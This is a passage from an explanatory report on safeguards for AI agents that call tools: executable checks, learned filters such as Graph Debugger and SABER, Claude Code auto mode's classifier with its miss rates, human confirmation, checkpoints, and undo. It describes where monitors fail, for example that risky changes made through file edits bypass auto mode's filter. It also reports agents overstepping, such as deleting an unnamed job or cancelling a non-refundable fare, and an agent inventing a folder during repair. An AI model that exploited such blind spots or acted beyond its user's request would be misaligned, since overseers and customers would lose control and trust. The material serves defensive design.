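These results are close to what we would expect if each corruption independently had a 43% chance of ruining the project. A single step wrongly marked as done always ruined it, because the check then blocked the agent from doing that step. With about two corruptions per project, the agent did no better than it had with only the conversation as a source of information. Random corruption isn't the same as a slow or outdated service, but the result shows how much such a check depends on correct facts.

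Staleness depends partly on timing. Suppose each booking has a 0.1% chance per minute that someone else edits it, and the agent makes 10,000 cancellations.

| Age of the facts at the moment of the write | Cancellations based on outdated facts |
|---|---|
| Five minutes, from earlier in the conversation | about 50 |
| One minute, from a delayed copy of the database | about 10 |
| Two seconds, from a fresh reading | about 0.3 |

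A check that rereads the booking just before the call removes most of the risk, but only if it reads the main database, not a copy. Only the service can remove the rest, by comparing version numbers when it makes the change. LeanGuard attaches a fingerprint of the state to each reading, so that comparison would be easy to add if the service supports it.

Failing closed helps when a field is blank or malformed, but not when an incomplete reply looks complete. Suppose a rule forbids a second refund on the same booking, and the payment service returns only the first 50 of a customer's 80 transactions. If the earlier refund is number 63, the check doesn't find it, evaluates the rule without an error and allows the second refund.

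NOMOS has an additional weakness here because it gets its facts from the customer's messages and the results of calls the agent has already made. It refuses a call if a prerequisite depends on a missing fact, but allows the call if a prohibition does. A prohibition on cancelling Saver tickets would therefore not protect Dana if the agent never read her booking, but the same rule written as a prerequisite, "the fare allows cancellation", would protect her.

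On a live service, a check that fails closed also refuses legitimate requests when it cannot get the facts it needs. If a rule needs facts from three systems, each independently unavailable 1% of the time, the check refuses about 3% of legitimate requests. Even in LeanGuard's simulated trial, 72 stops came from faults in the link to the benchmark. The refusal should therefore distinguish "the fare rules forbid this" from "the fare system did not respond".

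## Trials of learned filters, human confirmation and undo

An executable check can enforce only written conditions, and many mistakes violate none of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user told a coding agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The call was well formed, but the user had never named that job, and it could have been someone else's.

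A learned filter is a model trained to judge whether a proposed call is wrong or harmful. It can compare the call with the user's plain-language request and flag calls that no rule's author foresaw, but it doesn't provide the kind of proof that LeanGuard does. The filter may judge two wordings of the same request differently, so the developer has to measure its miss rate (the share of harmful calls it lets through) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless calls it stops).

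A filter also screens only the calls that an agent proposes. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) lists failing to invoke required tools among the common faults of agents, and Dana's skipped fare check is an example. The filter could not intervene until the agent proposed the cancel call.

### Graph Debugger: warnings before an action

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems*, trained a filter called Graph Debugger on records of past runs. It works as follows:

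1. A program turns the records into a graph whose points are actions and whose links carry the observations between them.
2. A neural network places each proposed action in one of six classes: no error, illegal, repeated, wrong target, prerequisite not met, or unnecessary for the next milestone.
3. If the network predicts an error with at least 60% confidence, the agent gets a warning that defines the error and gives three examples.
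4. The agent proposes another action, with up to three attempts per step.

The tests covered simulated household tasks, text games, science exercises and travel planning, with agents based on GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma3-27B. The network classified 62% to 93% of actions correctly.

Graph Debugger's 92.75% accuracy on travel planning with GPT-4o-mini is the highest of these figures but the least impressive. In that test, 92.7% of the actions contained no error, so a program that always answered "no error" would have done almost as well. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a filter when one class is so common.

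The paper's headline result is a 14.69% average improvement in the pass ratio, the share of tasks completed. The paper doesn't specify whether this is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points, and the detailed results match neither. Across the 12 combinations of agent and environment, the average rises from 55.8% to 65.6%, a gain of 9.8 percentage points, or 17.6% in relative terms.

More than a third of that gain comes from Gemma3 on travel planning, where the pass ratio rose from 55% to 97%. Without this combination, the average gain is 6.9 points. The pass ratio for travel planning records only whether the agent delivered a final plan. A GPT-4o judge classified only 8% of the same agent's actions correctly, yet using it still raised the agent's pass ratio to 92.7%. Much of the benefit for this combination therefore seems to come from a second attempt rather than from accurate diagnosis.

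### When warnings make agents worse

Zheng and colleagues also gave the agents warnings from four other detectors, which makes 48 comparisons with an unwarned agent. The pass ratio fell in 15 of them. Four of these results are doubtful because the paper prints the same numbers for a different measure, which looks like a copying error. Without those four, the pass ratio still fell in 11 of the 48 comparisons, nearly a quarter.

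Qwen2.5 completed 40.3% of the household tasks without warnings, but only 31.3% to 37.3% with warnings from the four detectors. Graph Debugger raised its score on these tasks to 44.8%, but didn't help it in the text games. Over five repetitions of the games, Qwen2.5 averaged 65.0% without warnings and 64.0% with them, while Gemma3 improved from 70.5% to 76.0%. When the researchers removed the examples from the warnings, Qwen2.5 fell from 65% to 50% in the text games, completing six fewer tasks out of 40.

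The warning prompt helps explain the losses. It tells the agent not to propose the same action again, so a false alarm steers the agent away from the right action. In the text games, the share of valid actions fell from 87–96% without warnings to 44–58% with the four other detectors. An invalid move in a game wastes a step, but an airline agent that abandons a correct cancellation may tell the customer something false.

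A small calculation shows when a warning does more harm than good. Let q be the chance that the agent's first proposal is right, c the share of wrong proposals that the filter catches, r the chance that the agent then finds the right one, and f the false-alarm rate. If the agent always abandons a flagged proposal, the change in its accuracy is

(1 − q) × c × r − q × f

The same filter can help a weak agent but harm a strong one. If c = 0.7, f = 0.2 and agents repair half their caught errors, an agent that is right 30% of the time improves to 48.5%, while one that is right 80% of the time drops to 71%.

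Asking an agent to reflect without new information carries a similar risk. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues that found self-correction without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve reasoning and can degrade it. In the text games, Reflexion did worse than the plain agent with both models tested, though by only one task in 40. Reflexion also lowered Qwen3-235B's success rate in the trials of learned workflows.

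### A safeguard placed at write calls

Cuadron and colleagues designed a safeguard, SABER, that interrupts the agent only when it is about to change something. A second language model watches for write calls and does three jobs:

- It rewrites the proposed call as a short description of its preconditions and effects, and asks the user to confirm it.
- It puts a summary of the most important rules in front of the agent just before the write, where the agent is less likely to overlook them.
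- It divides the conversation into blocks, summarises them and retrieves only those relevant to the user's latest message, so that old confirmations don't crowd the context.

With all three in place, Qwen3-Thinking improved by 11% on retail tasks and 7% on a coding benchmark. The exact size of its gain on airline tasks is uncertain because the abstract gives a relative gain of 28% and the introduction gives a gain of 19.7%. Claude improved by 9% and 7%.

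The three parts would protect different customers. A confirmation could save Omar's Oslo flight, because he knows he only asked for the price. It wouldn't help in Dana's case, because she would confirm a refund the airline doesn't owe her. Her case depends on the reminder, which could help only if the summary includes the rule about Saver tickets.

Language models played the confirming users in these trials. They had the customer's full instructions at every turn and don't get tired of answering, so the results are weak evidence of how carefully a real customer would read the request. After the user gives feedback, SABER also runs the agent's next action without asking again. If Omar rejects the Oslo cancellation and the agent then picks another wrong booking, SABER cancels that one without asking him.

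### Why filters often cover only write calls

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose 1 call in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 90% of harmful calls with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Over 100,000 calls:

| Type of call | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 999 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,089 |

Only 8% of the flagged calls are harmful. If b is the share of all calls that are harmful, the share of flagged calls that are harmful is

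c × b / (c × b + f × (1 − b))

Catching every harmful call would raise this share only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 15.3%.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to check fewer harmless calls. If 15% of the 100,000 calls are writes, about the share in the τ-bench runs, and all the harmful calls are writes, a filter that checks only writes examines 15,000 calls and flags 239, of which 90 are harmful. The airline catches the same mistakes with 850 fewer false alarms, and 38% of the flagged calls are now harmful.

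If a filter checks every call and has a 1% false-alarm rate per call, a harmless run of 50 calls has a 39% chance of being interrupted at least once. If the filter checks only seven writes, the chance is about 7%.

The calculation assumes that the filter judges writes as accurately as reads. This may be false, since a wrong cancellation can look exactly like a right one. A filter restricted to writes would also miss harmful reads, such as opening another customer's booking.

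### Claude Code's auto mode

A developer can train a dedicated model for this job, as Mou, Xue and colleagues did in *ToolSafe*, or instruct a general model to do it. Anthropic did the latter for Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most permission requests with a filter. Anthropic has published both of the filter's error rates.

Auto mode allows read calls without a check, as well as edits inside the project folder, which developers can review and reverse with version control. Everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside services, goes to the filter. The filter's first stage quickly allows or blocks each action, erring towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision.

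| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real calls by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that went too far | 6.6% | 17% |
| Calls flagged per 100,000, if 1 in 1,000 is harmful | about 8,585 | about 483 |
| Harmful calls among those flagged | about 93 | about 83 |

The last two rows apply the earlier base rate to Anthropic's percentages. The second stage makes about ten fewer correct blocks but avoids roughly 8,100 false alarms, which is probably worthwhile for a tool that people use all day. The agent receives a reason for each blocked call, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode hands over to a person.

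The 17% miss rate is uncertain because 9 misses in 52 cases are compatible with a true rate from 8% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude mistakes that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest for a filter to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the filter treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Treating Omar's approval for Rome as approval for Oslo is the same mistake.

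The filter receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's text because it could contain arguments for a bad action, and found that including this text and the tools' results worsened the filter's performance on the harmful actions. This design would have a serious weakness at an airline, because the fare type appears in a tool's result. The filter would receive only Dana's request, her yes and a matching cancel call, and would have no basis for blocking the call. A filter for customer service needs the relevant facts from the database, supplied by a program rather than by the agent.

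Miss rates also depend heavily on the test:

| Test of auto mode | Share of dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | 17% |
| 128 ambiguous scenarios in running software infrastructure | 81% |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the last from an outside stress test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The test used deliberately ambiguous scenarios, so 81% isn't an estimate for ordinary use. Many of the risky changes in the test went through file edits, which auto mode never sends to the filter. This shows that limiting a filter to certain calls works only if harmful actions can't be carried out through the calls it doesn't check.

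Some test sets also use a broad definition of harm. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) tests a filter called ProvenanceGuard and counts a run as misaligned if any write differs from the benchmark's expected sequence. This rule gives clear labels without a language model as judge, but it also counts harmless alternative solutions as misaligned. Runs in two of the datasets average just over two steps, so they show little of the slow build-up that led to Dana's cancellation.

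### How carefully people confirm

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are harmless and deserve approval, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but a controlled experiment gives better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which didn't run even if the tester approved it.

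The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers did worse as the session went on, refusing about 17% of commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They also added little to auto mode's filtering, refusing only six of the 116 commands it allowed.

The participants had no stake in the code, which may have made them less careful than they would be with their own projects, but they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic was testing its own product against the alternative, and the comparison doesn't give the filter's false-alarm rate in those sessions. Still, these problems don't easily explain such a large gap, at least for obvious dangers.

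Among sessions that the company's safety system flagged in ordinary use, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because people chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because a model graded the harm.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Many of these rejections may be matters of preference, since a plan gives users more to disagree with than a single command does. But the contrast suggests that people pay more attention to an occasional substantive decision than to a stream of similar commands.

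### What to show, and when to ask

Grigorev let a deletion run because the agent's explanation sounded reasonable. A confirmation should therefore show the effect of the call, using facts from the company's records. For Omar's Oslo booking:

| The person needs to know | Weak request | Useful request |
|---|---|---|
| What will change | "Run cancel_reservation?" | "Cancel your flight to Oslo" |
| The price | not shown | "You will pay a €90 fee" |
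| Whether it can be reversed | not shown | "The airline may sell your seat immediately" |
| The choices | "Continue?" | "Cancel Oslo" or "Keep Oslo" |

The right person also has to answer. Omar can say which flight he wants to cancel. If Dana's request needs an exception to the fare rules, which she can't authorise herself, a member of staff should receive it with the fare type, the booking date and the rule.

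If people were asked to confirm every write, they would soon click without reading. The benefit of one request is roughly the chance that the call is harmful, times the loss, times the chance that the person notices. If 1 write in 150 is harmful and costs €240, a person who catches 80% of such errors saves an average of €1.28 per request. If the person catches only 13.6%, as the testers did, the saving is €0.22, which may be less than the cost of their time.

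Confirmation makes the most sense for rare calls with large or irreversible effects, and where the person knows something the records don't contain. Only Omar knows whether he still wants to go to Oslo, for example, whereas a program can check Dana's fare more reliably than a tired employee can.

### Checkpoints restore the agent, not the airline

Suppose every safeguard has failed. The agent has cancelled Dana's Saver booking, the payment service has sent her €240, and an email has confirmed both. An hour later, the airline discovers the mistake.

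A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's own state, such as its conversation, notes and place in the workflow. Loading one from before the cancellation removes the agent's record of what it did, but the booking is still cancelled, the money is still in Dana's account, and she may have read the email. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs, and nearly all of those 35 made no change to an outside system.

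Restoring the agent can even add to the damage:

1. The harness saves a checkpoint after Dana agrees to the terms.
2. The agent cancels the flight, refunds €240 and triggers the email.
3. The harness crashes and loads the checkpoint.
4. The agent, whose context now shows an active booking and a customer waiting for her refund, calls the cancel function again.
5. The service replies that the booking is already cancelled, and the agent moves on to the refund.
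6. It writes a new refund request. If the new request has a different idempotency key, Dana receives another €240 and a second email.

Wang and colleagues point out that current frameworks often don't record which effects have already left the system. The remedy is for the harness to keep a journal of write calls outside the checkpoint. After a restore, it must compare the journal with the live services before letting the agent continue.

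*The Write Side of the Agent* (2026) recommends recording the time, the action's identifier, the agent's version, the idempotency key, the agent's reasoning and a snapshot of what the action is about to change. It calls the reasoning the most distinctive field. But the snapshot matters more for repairing Dana's booking, because staff need her old flight, seat and fare. The stated reasoning could help them find the wrong assumption, but it may not be the real cause of the call.

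### Transactions hold changes back

A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. In the airline's own database, Dana's cancellation could work like this:

1. The program opens a transaction, marks the booking as cancelled and records a refund as due. Nobody else can see these changes yet.
2. It checks the fare rules and the customer's confirmation.
3. If either check fails, it discards both changes, and Dana keeps her seat.
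4. If both succeed, it makes the changes permanent. Only then does a separate program send the payment and the email.

Step 2 is essential because the transaction would complete the forbidden cancellation with no technical error if there were no fare check. The transaction ensures that the airline won't cancel a booking without recording the refund.

The payment and the email have to wait until the end because the airline's database can't undo them. The program also can't keep a transaction open while a customer thinks, because this could block other staff from changing the booking. An agent that needs ten minutes of conversation should gather its facts and agreements first, then open the transaction only for the final second.

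*What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* goes further and proposes environments where irreversible actions are impossible or require explicit escalation. A delay achieves some of this. If the airline waited an hour before reselling a cancelled seat or sending a refund, staff could completely reverse Dana's cancellation within that hour. But every customer with a legitimate refund would also wait an hour longer.

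### Compensation repairs what has already happened

Once the effects are outside the airline's control, only compensation is left. The order of the steps matters:

1. Stop the agent, so that it makes no more changes to the booking.
2. Secure Dana's old seat before someone else buys it. If it has gone, hold a seat on a later flight.
3. Ask the payment service whether the refund has gone out, and cancel it if it hasn't.
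4. If it has, either ask Dana to return the €240 or write it off.
5. Send a second email that corrects the first.

Recovering the money before securing a seat could leave Dana with neither. Each step is also a new write call that can time out or run twice, so it needs its own journal entry and key. The result never quite matches the original state. As *Remediation* observes, nobody can unread an email. Dana may already have booked a train because of the email, and no correction by the airline will cancel that booking.

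*Remediation* also argues against letting a confused agent repair its own damage. After Gemini CLI lost Gupta's files, he asked it to reverse the operation, and it searched for them in a folder that had never existed. Dana's agent would start its repair from the same false assumption that her ticket was refundable. A fixed procedure or a member of staff should make the repair instead, using the journal and the database.

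Support for undo methods comes from established database practice and from accidents such as Replit's, where a rollback recovered the data. Measured trials of these methods with tool-using agents are much scarcer than trials of filters. A useful trial would interrupt an agent immediately after it issues a refund, restore it from a checkpoint and count the payments and emails that follow. Repeating the trial with and without an external journal would show how often a restored agent pays twice and how many of those duplicate payments the journal prevents.
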